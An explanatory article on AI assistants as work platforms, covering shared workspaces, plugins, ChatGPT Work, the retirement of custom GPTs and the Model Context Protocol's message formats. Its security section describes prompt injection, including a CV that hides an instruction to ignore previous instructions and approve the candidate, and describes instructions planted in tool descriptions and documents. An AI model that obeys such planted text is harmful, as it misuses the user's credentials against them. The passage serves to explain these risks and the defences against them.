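# AI assistants as work platforms: shared workspaces, plugins and the Model Context Protocol

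## What does it mean to call an assistant an operating system?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude began as chat programs in which a person typed a question and a language model answered. They now also keep a person's files and notes between conversations, run tasks on a schedule, and act in other companies' services, for example by searching a mailbox or editing a document. Teams also share assistants. An assistant's workspace consists of its files, memory, members, connected services and scheduled tasks. Plugins are packages that users install to connect the assistant to outside services. Many of those connections follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024.

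An AI assistant that stores files, hosts other companies' software and holds credentials for a user's accounts does much of what Windows or Android does. Since 2023, researchers and the companies that make these assistants have compared them to operating systems. The comparison helps explain how an assistant's parts fit together, but it also implies a kind of protection that assistants mostly lack.

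### From text to action

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes which tokens (words or fragments of words) are likely to come next. Software appends one of them to the text, and the model runs again. The text it receives at each step is its context. In an assistant, the context includes the user's question, the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, saved notes and the contents of documents. The context has a maximum size. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023), which describes a system that gives models a long-term memory, lists limits of 8,000 tokens for the first GPT-4 and 128,000 for its successor, GPT-4 Turbo. The model itself retains nothing between conversations. If an assistant "remembers" a user's birthday, software has saved the date somewhere and copied it back into the context.

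Such a model can only produce text. To let it act, developers write tools, which are ordinary functions such as "search files" or "send email", and put a description of each one into the context. They also train the model on examples until it produces tool calls where a tool would help. A tool call is text in a fixed format that names a tool and gives its inputs. In MemGPT (Packer et al.), a parser reads the model's output and checks the inputs. If they are valid, the software runs the function and adds the result, or an error message if something went wrong, to the context. The model then runs again with the updated context.

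Many jobs need several calls in a row. In MemGPT, the model can attach a flag to a call so that the software runs the model again as soon as the result arrives. Without the flag, the system waits for the next event, such as a user message or a timer. An agent is an assistant, or a process that an assistant starts, that repeats this loop many times and chooses its own tool calls. *AIOS* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a travel agent that breaks a trip into steps, then books flights, reserves hotels, makes the payments and updates the calendar. A conventional booking program could do the same, but only in a sequence that a programmer had set in advance.

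Suppose a user has connected a document store and a mailbox to an assistant and types "find the contract and email it to Ana".

1. The assistant's software assembles the context: standing instructions, tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the new request.
2. The model generates a call to the file-search tool with the query "contract". The software checks the call and passes it to the document store together with an access token, a credential that the store issued when the user connected the account. Back come three file names.
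3. Two of the names look plausible, so the model generates calls to read both files. The full text of each now sits in the context, next to the user's request.
4. The model settles on the more recent file and generates a search for "Ana" in the address book, which holds two people of that name. A careful assistant asks the user at this point. A hasty one takes whichever Ana wrote last week.
5. The model generates a call to the mail tool with an address, a covering line and the file. The software may first show an approval request, a question that asks the user to allow or refuse this one action. It then hands the message to the mail service, with the token for the mailbox.
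6. The mail service reports success. The model generates a closing message that contains no tool call, and the loop ends.

Ordinary software, not the model, accessed the mailbox. But the model's output determined which contract the software sent and to which Ana, and the mail service received only a valid request from the user's own account.

### Where the comparison comes from

Andrej Karpathy, who had worked at OpenAI and run the AI group at Tesla, popularized the idea in a September 2023 post, the last lines of which Simon Willison (2023) quoted on his blog. Karpathy proposed that people see a language model not as a chatbot but as "the kernel process of a new Operating System", one that coordinates a browser, a code interpreter, files and memory. The kernel is the core of an operating system. It starts programs, divides memory and processor time among them, and controls access to files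 and devices. To open a file, a program must send the kernel a request, known as a system call.

*LLM as OS, Agents as Apps* (Ge, Ren and colleagues, December 2023) spells out the analogy part by part. The model is the kernel, the context is memory, external storage is the file system, tools are devices and programming libraries, and agents are the applications.

Packer and colleagues implemented one idea from operating-system design. A computer can give its programs the illusion of more memory than it has by moving data between memory and disk. MemGPT does this with the model's context and a database. When the context is, say, 70% full, the software inserts a warning, and the model can then save what matters through tool calls. When the context is full, the software replaces a batch of old messages with a summary, while the originals stay searchable in the database. On questions about earlier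 conversations, GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly by itself and 92.5% with MemGPT. The comparison was uneven because plain GPT-4 had only a lossy summary to work from, while MemGPT could search the whole record, but providing that access is largely the purpose of the design.

The AIOS paper by Mei and colleagues, which shares several authors with Ge's, gives the model a different role. In AIOS the model is a "core", the counterpart of a processor, and the kernel is ordinary software that queues requests, manages memory and runs tools. Running the model becomes one system call among others. Mei and colleagues tested the design with up to 250 agents in the default setting and up to 2,000 in a separate test of scale, all competing for a single model that could handle one prompt at a time. In a comparison of scheduling methods, serving requests in order of arrival cut the total running time from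 152.1 minutes to 74.2, largely because agents no longer kept submitting prompts that did not fit into the graphics processor's memory. Karpathy (2025), in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, also described the model as the equivalent of a processor. Whether the model is the kernel or the processor determines which component is supposed to enforce the rules, which matters a great deal below.

The companies use the term more loosely. In October 2025 OpenAI let outside firms such as Spotify, Canva and Zillow offer apps inside ChatGPT. PC Gamer's *Kiss goodbye to your smartphone OS* quotes Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, describing it as becoming an operating system "where you can come and use applications". A user starts an app by mentioning it in the chat, and on first use ChatGPT asks whether to connect it, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT now runs apps* (2025). Turley told Axios, in *OpenAI's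 push to make ChatGPT the new OS* (2025), that ChatGPT obviously runs on something else, so "it's not a real OS in that sense". His claim is about where people will go to use software, and it could come true whether or not the engineering analogy holds.

For the products that people use today, the parts line up roughly as follows.

| Operating system | Assistant | Where the likeness runs out |
|---|---|---|
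| Application | Plugin | An application is code; a plugin usually also contains written instructions for the model to read |
| File | Document or note in workspace storage | The model can use a file only once its text is in the context |
| System call | Tool call | A programmer wrote the code that makes a system call; a model generates a tool call from whatever text is in front of it |
| User account | Connected account | A user account keeps one person's files from another; a connected account lends one person's authority to the assistant |
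| Main memory | Context | A kernel gives each program its own region of memory; the context is one continuous text |

### Where it breaks down

MemGPT and AIOS both show that the comparison works for managing scarce resources, which are context in MemGPT and processor time in AIOS. Operating systems must also keep programs from harming one another, and here the analogy has a serious problem.

A kernel does this job by fixed rules. Each program has its own memory, which other programs cannot read without permission. When a program asks to delete a file, the kernel checks whether that program, running for that user, may delete it, regardless of what the file says. If someone sends a letter containing the sentence "delete everything in this folder", a word processor only displays the sentence. Attackers do exploit bugs in kernels, but such a bug is a defect in a rule, which a programmer can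 find and repair.

An assistant puts the letter into the same context as the user's request, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions, and a model computes its output from all of it together. Developers can label the letter as data and train the model to give such text less weight. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) objects in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that these methods impose a distinction between instruction and data on "a technology that inherently does not distinguish between the two".

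Prompt injection attacks exploit this by getting the model to follow instructions contained in the data it reads. The Record, a security news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. The name recalls SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data, which is why the NCSC expects that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*.

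AIOS already contains a good reply to these objections. If the model is the processor and not the kernel, the software around it can enforce the rules, and nobody has to trust the model to do so. Mei and colleagues include an access manager, which sorts agents into privilege groups, refuses an agent's request for another agent's data unless the groups permit it, and asks the user to confirm irreversible operations such as deletion. The wording of a letter cannot change the table that the access manager consults. *Prompt Injection Can't Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (Security Boulevard, 2025) similarly advises assuming that an attacker can override the model's instructions, and using outside controls on identity and authorisation to limit the damage. In the contract example, a token that permits reading mail but not sending it would stop any email from leaving, whatever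 the two contracts contained.

The reply is right within limits, but those limits are partly untested because the experiments in the AIOS paper measure speed and task performance and include no attacks. The software layer was also incomplete in places when *MemOS* (2025) proposed a fuller system for managing a model's memory. *MemOS* argues that giving a model tools to read and write memory does not by itself provide access control, just as system calls alone do not make an operating system. There is also a harder problem, which predates language models.

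A confused deputy is a program that a person induces to do something the program has the authority to do and the person does not. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

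The story is a problem for the reply because Tymshare had a real operating system, which applied its rule correctly. The rule could take account of which program was making a request, but not on whose behalf. In Hardy's phrase, the compiler "serves two masters", and it had no way to indicate to the system whose authority it was using at a given moment. An assistant that has read a hidden instruction in a contract is in the same position when it calls the mail tool. Whether it is acting on the user's request or the hidden instruction, the call comes from the same assistant, in the same privilege group, with the same valid token.

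Hardy proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. This works because a programmer can write the compiler so that it always uses the user's capability for debugging output and its own for statistics. In an assistant, a model chooses which permission to use each time, based on a context that several parties have contributed to. This is why the NCSC calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

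Rules outside the model can limit which actions an assistant may take, but the model still chooses among them. A rule that allows mail only to colleagues stops the assistant from sending a contract to a stranger. It doesn't stop the assistant from sending a colleague the wrong contract, or a salary list in response to a hidden instruction. Tighter rules would catch more of these cases, but they would also block more of the tasks that people want an assistant to do with their mail.

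## How did chat assistants become workspaces with plugins?

Chat assistants gained workspace features one at a time. In March 2023 OpenAI let ChatGPT call a few outside services. By October 2026 a company could give ChatGPT shared files, a schedule and a separate memory for each project, and could add it to the company's Slack channels. Several steps in between were second attempts at something OpenAI had already tried.

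### The early attempts

A ChatGPT plugin in 2023 consisted mainly of a description of a company's web service, which the model read to generate requests to that service. OpenAI withdrew these plugins in April 2024. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman has since admitted that they "didn't work at all because the models weren't ready", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work*.

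His explanation is plausible, because a long job needs many correct tool calls in a row. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time and never recovers from a mistake finishes a ten-step job about a third of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 90% of the time, so a small gain per step can decide whether the product is usable. Every plugin description and result also took up space in the first GPT-4's small context.

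But Brockman was speaking as his company prepared to try plugins again, and blaming weak models was convenient because models have improved so much. Plugins have changed too. A 2023 plugin connected the model to a service but gave it little guidance on how to do a job with it, whereas a 2026 plugin usually includes that guidance. Models and plugins improved over the same period, and his remark doesn't distinguish their effects.

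In November 2023, OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that somebody has set up with guidance for one purpose. According to OpenAI's help page *GPTs in ChatGPT*, a custom GPT can include instructions, reference files and selected capabilities such as web search. It can also connect to outside services through ready-made apps or "actions" that its builder defines. However, it can't draw on the user's saved notes or earlier chats in a new conversation.

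Connectors, which OpenAI made generally available in September 2025, let ChatGPT search Gmail, Outlook, SharePoint, GitHub and other services in ordinary chats. Users previously had to switch on individual connectors in every new chat. OpenAI's *More ways to work with your team and tools in ChatGPT* (2025) explains that, after the update, ChatGPT chose the relevant connector based on the question. According to Brockman, the 2023 models were not ready to do this. The apps from outside firms followed a month later.

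Most of these work connections only read data. In March 2026 OpenAI added write actions for Microsoft and Google services, so that ChatGPT could draft an email in Outlook, create a spreadsheet or set up a meeting. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026), a changelog for its plan for smaller companies, notes that these actions stayed off until an administrator enabled them. A mistaken write action is worse than a mistaken search, which wastes a little time, because it changes something that other people rely on.

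### From coding agents to office work

The agents that now do office work grew out of tools for programmers. Anthropic developed Claude Cowork from its coding agent, Claude Code. Cowork plans and carries out multistep tasks for people who don't write software. Early in 2026, Anthropic added plugins to Cowork for legal work, sales, marketing and data analysis. Shares in American and European software and professional-services companies fell in response, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Work to automate workplace tasks as AI race intensifies*.

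OpenAI did the same with Codex, its own coding agent. On 26 March 2026 it opened a directory of the new kind of plugins for Codex, which are installable bundles that can combine skills, app connections and settings for MCP servers. A skill is a file of reusable instructions that the assistant loads when a task needs them. In June OpenAI added six plugins for particular kinds of work, including sales and investment banking, and another 66 that each connect a single app.

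Meanwhile, OpenAI was building workspace agents for teams. They began to reach customers in April 2026 and became generally available on 21 May. A team builds an agent for a recurring job, connects it to services such as Google Drive and Slack, and publishes it in a directory for colleagues. The agent can run on a schedule or answer in a Slack channel. Individual users already had ChatGPT Agent, which Fox Business describes as a merger of two earlier products, Operator and deep research.

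ChatGPT Work, launched in July 2026, combined most of these features in one product. It is an agent inside ChatGPT that works across a user's apps and files to produce finished documents, spreadsheets or presentations. Its connections are listed in a "Unified Plugins Directory", which at launch included Gmail, Outlook, Slack, Salesforce, Adobe and GitHub. Users can choose a plugin by typing "@" and its name, or let ChatGPT choose. Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* reports that the redesigned desktop app combines the chat assistant, Work and Codex, and also lets the agent operate other programs and move files on the user's computer. The app includes a web browser, and OpenAI announced the end of Atlas, its separate browser, the day Work launched.

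The Decoder found it hard to tell from the announcement how much was new, because scheduled tasks, plugins and computer use already existed in ChatGPT or Codex. Its reporter judged Work to be mostly a rebranding of Codex for office workers. OpenAI's changelogs support this, dating plugins in Codex to March, scheduled agents to April and computer use on Windows to May, all before the July launch.

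Codex had served mainly developers, but Work was available in the desktop app on every plan, including the free one. An accounts clerk who had never opened a coding tool could now run an agent with access to local files.

OpenAI's claims for the launch describe what Work is meant to do, not how much people use it. The company says that Work can keep going for hours, and that from one prompt it can turn customer research into a campaign brief and then adapt the marketing material for different countries. OpenAI's published usage figures are much broader. It counted more than 5 million business users of ChatGPT in September 2025, and its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) refers to a "collective" 1.2 billion weekly users a year later, which includes people who only ask ChatGPT for a recipe once a week. Neither figure measures how many people have installed a plugin or left an agent running overnight.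 The fall in share prices after the release of Cowork's plugins reflects investors' expectations and doesn't measure customer use either.

Since the launch, OpenAI has made agents less dependent on a person's request to start work. A scheduled task runs without anyone typing. From 25 August 2026, a task could also start when a Gmail message arrived, someone posted in a Slack channel or a proposed code change on GitHub was updated. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) suggests using this to draft next steps after a client leaves feedback in Slack, in which case the client starts the run, perhaps without knowing it.

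### What a workspace contains

A ChatGPT project keeps related chats, files and instructions in one place. Teams have been able to share projects since September 2025. Members with chat access can read and use everything in the project, and those with edit access can also change its instructions and files and invite others. The project has its own private memory, so ChatGPT can use a detail from one member when answering another. In OpenAI's example, an account manager uploads notes from a client call, and a colleague then asks ChatGPT to summarise them before a demonstration.

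More ways to share came in the autumn of 2026, most of them listed in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026). Members can share files and folders from a library. A file belongs to the owner of its folder, so a person who uploads a document to a colleague's folder loses the document if they later lose access to the folder. Coworkers can also form a team and share single Pages with it, or entire Spaces, which are larger. Joining a team does not expose a member's personal chats or connected accounts to the other members.

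Sites are small web applications, such as dashboards or project trackers, that ChatGPT builds from a description and then hosts. They can use the same connections as the assistant. For example, a private Site might show a visitor open issues from a company's tracking software once the visitor approves read-only access to their own account there. In October OpenAI began to offer "tunnels", which connect a Site to services on a company's private network without making those services public.

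OpenAI has handled recurring work in two ways. With a feature introduced in August, a user can share a scheduled task as a copy. The recipient adjusts the instructions, connects their own accounts and runs it separately. With team tasks, introduced on 29 September, several people maintain a single task, such as one that posts a weekly project update to Slack. The team's owner can enable one account's connection for everyone, so teammates don't each have to connect the same service. That account's access then determines what the task can read and do, regardless of who last edited the instructions.

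Employees can use @ChatGPT without opening ChatGPT, by mentioning it in a Slack or Microsoft Teams channel or sending it a direct message. It can answer questions, summarise the discussion or draft a document. Administrators write its standing instructions and choose its connections. Everyone in a shared conversation sees its replies, including anything it looked up through those connections.

OpenAI has since dropped its "synced" connectors, which copied data from services such as GitHub, SharePoint and Dropbox ahead of time. It had promoted them in September 2025 as a way to get faster answers. In August 2026 it shut down the copies that individual users had authorised, and by 16 October it had also retired those that administrators managed. It now directs customers to apps that query Google Drive, SharePoint and Microsoft Teams when a user makes a request.

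### The end of custom GPTs

Plugins could carry instructions, reference files and connections, so they could do most of what custom GPTs did. On 11 September 2026 OpenAI published a plan to retire custom GPTs. Affected Enterprise workspaces could start migrating on 22 September and could no longer create new GPTs from 26 October. Standard retirement is due on 11 December. Personal accounts can no longer create GPTs either. Gestión's *OpenAI eliminará los ChatGPT personalizados desde el 11 de diciembre* reported a November notice to users that repeated the December date.

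In October OpenAI gave 11 February 2027 as the retirement date for Enterprise customers with an approved deferral and for workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*, an independent guide from Comms With AI, reports that this date has since moved to 28 February, while the 11 December date is unchanged. Its author checked the companies' own pages on 4 December.

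Migration converts most, but not all, of a GPT. *Por que a OpenAI desistiu dos GPTs personalizados* (França, 2026) describes where the main parts go, and *Retiro de GPT personalizados* (Blanco, 2026) covers what is lost.

| Part of a custom GPT | What becomes of it |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Become skills in the plugin |
| Knowledge files | Stay as reference documents |
| Connected apps | Become part of the plugin |
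| Custom actions | The creator has to rebuild them |
| Unpublished edits | Do not transfer |
| Existing users' access | The creator has to share the plugin again |
| Past conversations | Users can still open them |

Access has caused the most trouble. According to enlinea.pe's *ChatGPT* (2026), the creator can submit the plugin to the public directory, where OpenAI reviews it and may reject it, or send it to people as a ZIP file. Users cannot migrate somebody else's GPT. If its creator has lost interest, their only option is to rebuild what they can in a project. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* adds that a public GPT made in an affected Enterprise workspace retires on that workspace's schedule, even for people who open it from a personal account. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum about access after migration had drawn 112 replies by 18 November.

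Google is making nearly the same change. Its Gems were custom versions of the Gemini assistant, each with a separate conversation. Their replacements, Skills, work inside the main chat. The user types a slash and picks one, or Gemini applies one that matches the request. A company can use one skill for its brand rules and another for its tone of voice in the same conversation, whereas Gem users had to copy text from one bot to another (Infobae, *Gemini tiene nuevos nombres*, 2026). The rollout began in October 2026, and Google plans to complete the switch no sooner than March 2027 for businesses and June 2027 for schools and universities (McNeal, *Google maps out transition plan to replace Gemini Gems with Skills*, 2026).

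### How the rivals differ

Where an agent runs determines whether it can access a user's local files and whether it stops when the user closes their laptop. ChatGPT Work runs remotely for people on the web or a phone, and accesses local files through the desktop app. Anthropic brought Cowork to the web and mobile shortly before ChatGPT Work appeared, which The Decoder interpreted as a pre-emptive move. Google's agent, formerly called Spark and now Task, runs on virtual machines in Google's data centres, so it can watch flight prices after the user has locked their phone.

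All of them can work with much more than documents. Task operates apps and websites, and gives control back to the user when a site asks for a password or payment details. ChatGPT Work also leaves the login to the user, but the session may stay open for later tasks. Some of its plugins handle sensitive data. One reads and sends a person's iMessages from a Mac, and by default asks the user to approve a message before sending it. Another gives hospital staff read-only access to patient records in Epic, a widely used health-record system. In November 2026 Anthropic began letting users open Adobe, Atlassian and Box tools inside Claude, where either the user or Claude can make changes, according to ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT में आया नया Businesses फीचर* (2026). The same update gave Claude its own whiteboards and spreadsheets.

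Other companies' agents need services that Microsoft and Slack provide. Microsoft also competes directly with those companies through its own agent, Copilot Cowork, which it unveiled soon after Anthropic unveiled its agent. When OpenAI widened the permissions that ChatGPT requests in Outlook, Teams and SharePoint, customers' Microsoft administrators had to approve the change before new users could connect. Slack hosts @ChatGPT and workspace agents in its channels, and a company needs both its Slack administrator and its ChatGPT administrator to install @ChatGPT.

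On a personal ChatGPT account, users can add plugins from the directory or upload one as a file. In an Enterprise workspace, administrators decide which plugins each role may install. Google's Skills were more restricted at first. In October, users could write a skill but could not yet share it or attach files from Google Drive. Copilot and Claude now accept skill files, but employers decide whether employees may upload them, and Comms With AI tells staff to ask their IT department before planning to use them.

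Google and Microsoft build their skills on the same open file format, SKILL.md, which is plain text with simple formatting. A team can therefore write its instructions once and move them from one company's assistant to another's. Connections are harder to move, because a text file cannot log in to a mailbox or search it.

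## How does the Model Context Protocol work?

Suppose ten assistants each need to work with the same hundred services. If developers connect each pair separately, they have to write and maintain 10 × 100 = 1,000 connections. With a shared protocol, each assistant and each service needs only one implementation, for a total of 10 + 100 = 110 implementations. Adding an eleventh assistant then takes one new implementation instead of a hundred new connections.

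Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presents MCP as the answer to this problem. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created the protocol at Anthropic, which released it with ready-made connections for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems.

The figure of 110 is a best case, because it assumes that everyone implements the same version with the same optional features. MCP also standardises only the connection. It does not specify how an application uses its model or what it puts in the context (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Two assistants can connect to the same mailbox through MCP, and one may still pick the wrong tool more often than the other.

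### Hosts, clients and servers

In MCP, the host is the assistant application, such as Claude or ChatGPT, and a server is a program that offers tools and data. A server can run in a company's data centre or on the user's laptop. The host creates a client for each server it connects to, and each client exchanges messages only with its own server.

In the earlier example, a user asked an assistant to find a contract and email it to Ana. If both services use MCP, the host runs one client for the document store's server and another for the mail server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the host and each server receives only the information it needs. The document server therefore receives the search query "contract" but not the request to email Ana, and it has no view of the mail server.

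Text can still travel from one server to the other through the model. The document server returns the contract, the host adds it to the context, and the model can then copy any part of it into a call to the mail server. The user wants that here, but the separation between servers doesn't prevent unwanted copying, so any check has to happen in the host.

Besides tools, servers can offer resources and prompts. A resource is a piece of data that the host can read and add to the context. Each resource has an address, such as `file:///contracts/2026.txt`. A prompt is a reusable template, such as a standard request for a contract review with a blank for the file name.

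Hosts and servers communicate in JSON-RPC, a convention for running a function in another program by sending it structured text. A request contains an `id`, the name of a method and the method's inputs. The response repeats the `id`, so the client can match it to the request, and contains either a result or an error. JSON-RPC also has notifications, which need no response.

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines two standard ways to carry these messages. With stdio (standard input and output), the client starts the server as a separate process on the same computer, and the two exchange messages, one per line. With Streamable HTTP, the client sends each message to a web address, and the server replies with either a single JSON object or a stream of updates that ends in the result. The messages have the same meaning either way. A developer might choose stdio for a tool that edits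 files on a laptop, and Streamable HTTP for a service with thousands of customers.

### One tool call, message by message

Before the model can search for the contract, the client has to find out which tools the document server offers. It sends this request:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/list",
  "params": { "_meta": {
    "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
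    "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
      { "name": "example-assistant", "version": "1.0" },
    "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
  } }
}
```

The `_meta` block gives the version of MCP, the name of the client software and the optional features it supports, of which this client has none. Every request needs such a block, but the later examples omit it to save space. The server answers with its list, which here contains a single tool:

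```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [{
      "name": "search_files",
      "description": "Find documents that match a query",
      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": { "query": { "type": "string" } },
        "required": ["query"]
      }
    }],
    "ttlMs": 300000, "cacheScope": "private"
  }
}
```

The input schema formally describes the inputs the tool accepts, in this case one piece of text called `query`. The last line allows the client to reuse the list for 300,000 milliseconds (five minutes) and bars shared caches from storing it for other users.

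The host then copies the tool's name, description and schema into the context, next to the user's request. The model generates a call to `search_files` in whatever format its developer trained it to use. This step lies outside MCP. The server's developer wrote the description that the model relies on, and an attacker can plant instructions there. The host translates the model's output into an MCP request:

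```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_files",
    "arguments": { "query": "contract" }
  }
}
```

The server runs the search and returns the result:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{
      "type": "text",
      "text": "contract_2025.txt, contract_2026.txt, contract_template.txt"
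    }],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The host adds the three file names to the context and runs the model again.

MCP reports tool errors in two ways because a model can fix only some of them. If the client names a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a JSON-RPC error, which usually points to a fault in the software. If the tool exists but rejects an input, such as a date in the wrong format, the server returns an ordinary result that explains the problem and has `isError` set to `true`. The Model Context Protocol project's page on tools advises hosts to give that explanation to the model, which can then correct the date and try again.

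The same page recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but the protocol doesn't require this, so a host that never asks for approval still complies. Hosts also have to handle tools that share a name. If a document server and a mail server both offer a tool called `search`, the project suggests that the host prefix each tool's name with an identifier for its server. The name a server gives itself isn't a reliable identifier, because two servers may use the same one.

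### Why the July 2026 revision removed sessions

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the project, MCP began as a way for one application to exchange messages with a program on the same computer. The two programs opened with a handshake, in which they exchanged version numbers and lists of optional features, and stored those details for the rest of the connection. Over HTTP, the server could also issue a session ID, which the client had to include in every later request.

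The session handshake works badly for a large web service, which runs many copies of its server program. A load balancer passes each request to one of the copies, often the next in turn. If copy 1 performed the handshake and the next request goes to copy 2, copy 2 has no record of the client. Operators can configure the load balancer to send each client to the same copy every time, but Hefner and Roth (2025), in *Make MCP Stateless*, call such arrangements complex and fragile. When a copy crashes, its sessions are lost and the clients have to repeat the handshake.

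That argument is against the handshake, and the project could have accepted it while keeping sessions as an option. Alexander (2026) argued in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* for removing sessions completely because the definition of a session varied between assistants. ChatGPT started a new one for every tool call, most desktop applications kept one from launch until the user quit, and web applications typically started one whenever the page loaded.

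If a shop's server stored a customer's basket in the session, a customer using ChatGPT would lose the basket before the next tool call. In a desktop application, all open conversations would share one basket, so an item chosen in one chat could end up in an order from another. The shop's developer could not fix either problem, because the assistant controlled when a session began and ended.

Sessions also made tool lists harder to reuse. A server could change its list during a session, so a client had to request the list again in each new session to guarantee an up-to-date list, even if the server's tools never changed. If an agent started 20 subagents that each used the same 10 servers, they had to make 200 list requests. Without sessions, the main agent can make 10 requests, one per server, and share the lists with its subagents. Alexander points out that making sessions optional would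 not have helped, because a client can't determine in advance which servers use them.

The revision of 28 July 2026 removed the handshake and sessions. Each request now contains the details that the two sides used to exchange at the start, so any copy of the server can answer it. If a server doesn't support the client's version of MCP, it returns an error that lists the versions it does support, and the client tries again. A client can request this information earlier with `server/discover`.

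Over HTTP, each request also repeats the method and the tool name in its headers, the short labelled lines that precede the main content. A company's gateway can read only these headers to limit how often employees call a particular tool. According to the Model Context Protocol project's release-candidate post, a server must reject a request whose headers and content don't match. Otherwise a client could label a deletion as a harmless search.

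In its final release post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project cites endorsements of the new design from companies such as Cloudflare and Google Cloud, but gives no measurements of how much removing sessions improved speed or reliability. The case for this design is still fairly strong, because web services have long used self-contained requests for the same reasons.

With this change, a client can no longer reconnect and resume an interrupted response. A broken connection now cancels the request, and the client has to send it again. If the mail server had already sent the contract when the connection broke, the second request could send it again, unless the server recognises the duplicate. Hefner and Roth recommend Tasks, an extension described below, for developers who need to recover results after a disconnection.

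### How a server keeps track without a session

A server can still store a shopping basket. One tool creates the basket and returns a handle, an identifier such as `bsk_a1b2c3`. The model includes the handle whenever it calls the tool that adds an item, so the server can look up the right basket. Many services already worked this way. For instance, GitHub's server returns a number when a model creates a pull request (a proposed code change), and later calls use that number.

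Handles are more flexible than sessions because a model can have several. Alexander describes a main agent that sends subagents to research products. They should all add to the same basket, but each needs its own browser so they don't interfere with one another. Subagents that shared the main agent's session would also share its browser, while subagents with their own sessions would get separate baskets. With handles, the main agent gives every subagent the same basket handle, and each subagent creates its own browser.

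A handle also remains available after the user closes the application, because it is saved in the conversation. The user can reopen the chat on a phone the next day, and the model can continue with the same basket if the server hasn't deleted it. The server still has to check who is making each request, since anyone who reads the conversation could copy the handle.

The weakness is that the model now has to keep track of the handle. It might get a character wrong, or lose the handle when the host summarises a long conversation, as MemGPT does. Alexander replies that models already copy file paths and web addresses reliably, and that a model which loses the handle in a summary would probably have lost track of the basket's contents anyway. He presents this as an observation about current models and gives no measured error rate. Servers can reduce the problem by providing a tool that lists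 a user's existing baskets, though the protocol doesn't require one.

### How a server asks the user a question

Sometimes a server needs more information halfway through a tool call. For example, the mail server's `send_file` tool might look up a recipient by name and find two people called Ana. Before July 2026, the server would have sent a question to the client and kept the connection open until the answer came back, which could take a long time.

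It now uses Multi Round-Trip Requests. The server ends the call straight away with a result that contains its question:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": { "recipient": {
      "method": "elicitation/create",
      "params": {
        "mode": "form",
        "message": "Which Ana should receive the file?",
        "requestedSchema": {
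          "type": "object",
          "properties": { "name": {
            "type": "string",
            "enum": ["Ana Ruiz", "Ana Petrova"]
          } },
          "required": ["name"]
        }
      }
    } },
    "requestState": "c3RlcC0x"
  }
}
```

The host shows the user a form with the two names. When the user picks one, the client repeats the original call under a new `id` and adds the answer:

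```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 8, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_file",
    "arguments": { "to": "Ana", "file": "contract_2026.txt" },
    "inputResponses": { "recipient": {
      "action": "accept",
      "content": { "name": "Ana Ruiz" }
    } },
    "requestState": "c3RlcC0x"
  }
}
```

The server writes the `requestState` value for its own later use, and the client returns it unchanged when it repeats the call. The value and the repeated call contain everything needed to continue, so a different copy of the server can handle the second request.

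Supabase, a company that hosts databases, had already been running its MCP server without sessions, so it could not easily ask users questions. In the July release post, Supabase's head of product describes plans for the server to ask users to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. The server's developer has to build in such questions, whereas a host can show its own approval request for any tool call, even when the server has no questions built in.

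A server can send the user a question only while it is handling a request from the client. This prevents the server from showing the user a form unprompted, although the request may have come from an agent that the user left running.

### Long tasks and interactive pages

MCP extensions are optional features that developers maintain separately from the core protocol. The Tasks extension is for tool calls that take minutes or hours, such as processing a large batch of invoices. An MCP task is one such call and is unrelated to ChatGPT's scheduled tasks.

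Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes how clients and servers handle a call that the server expects to take a long time. The client first declares that it supports the Tasks extension. The server responds to the call with a task ID and a suggested interval for checking progress. The client then requests the status at that interval until the task completes, fails or is cancelled. If the server needs an answer from the user partway through, it changes the status to `input_required` and includes the question. A client that saved the task ID can use it to resume after a crash.

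Clients can also ask a server to cancel a task, but the server only has to acknowledge the request and may keep working. If a user presses "stop" while an agent is sending 500 invoices, the remaining invoices may still be sent.

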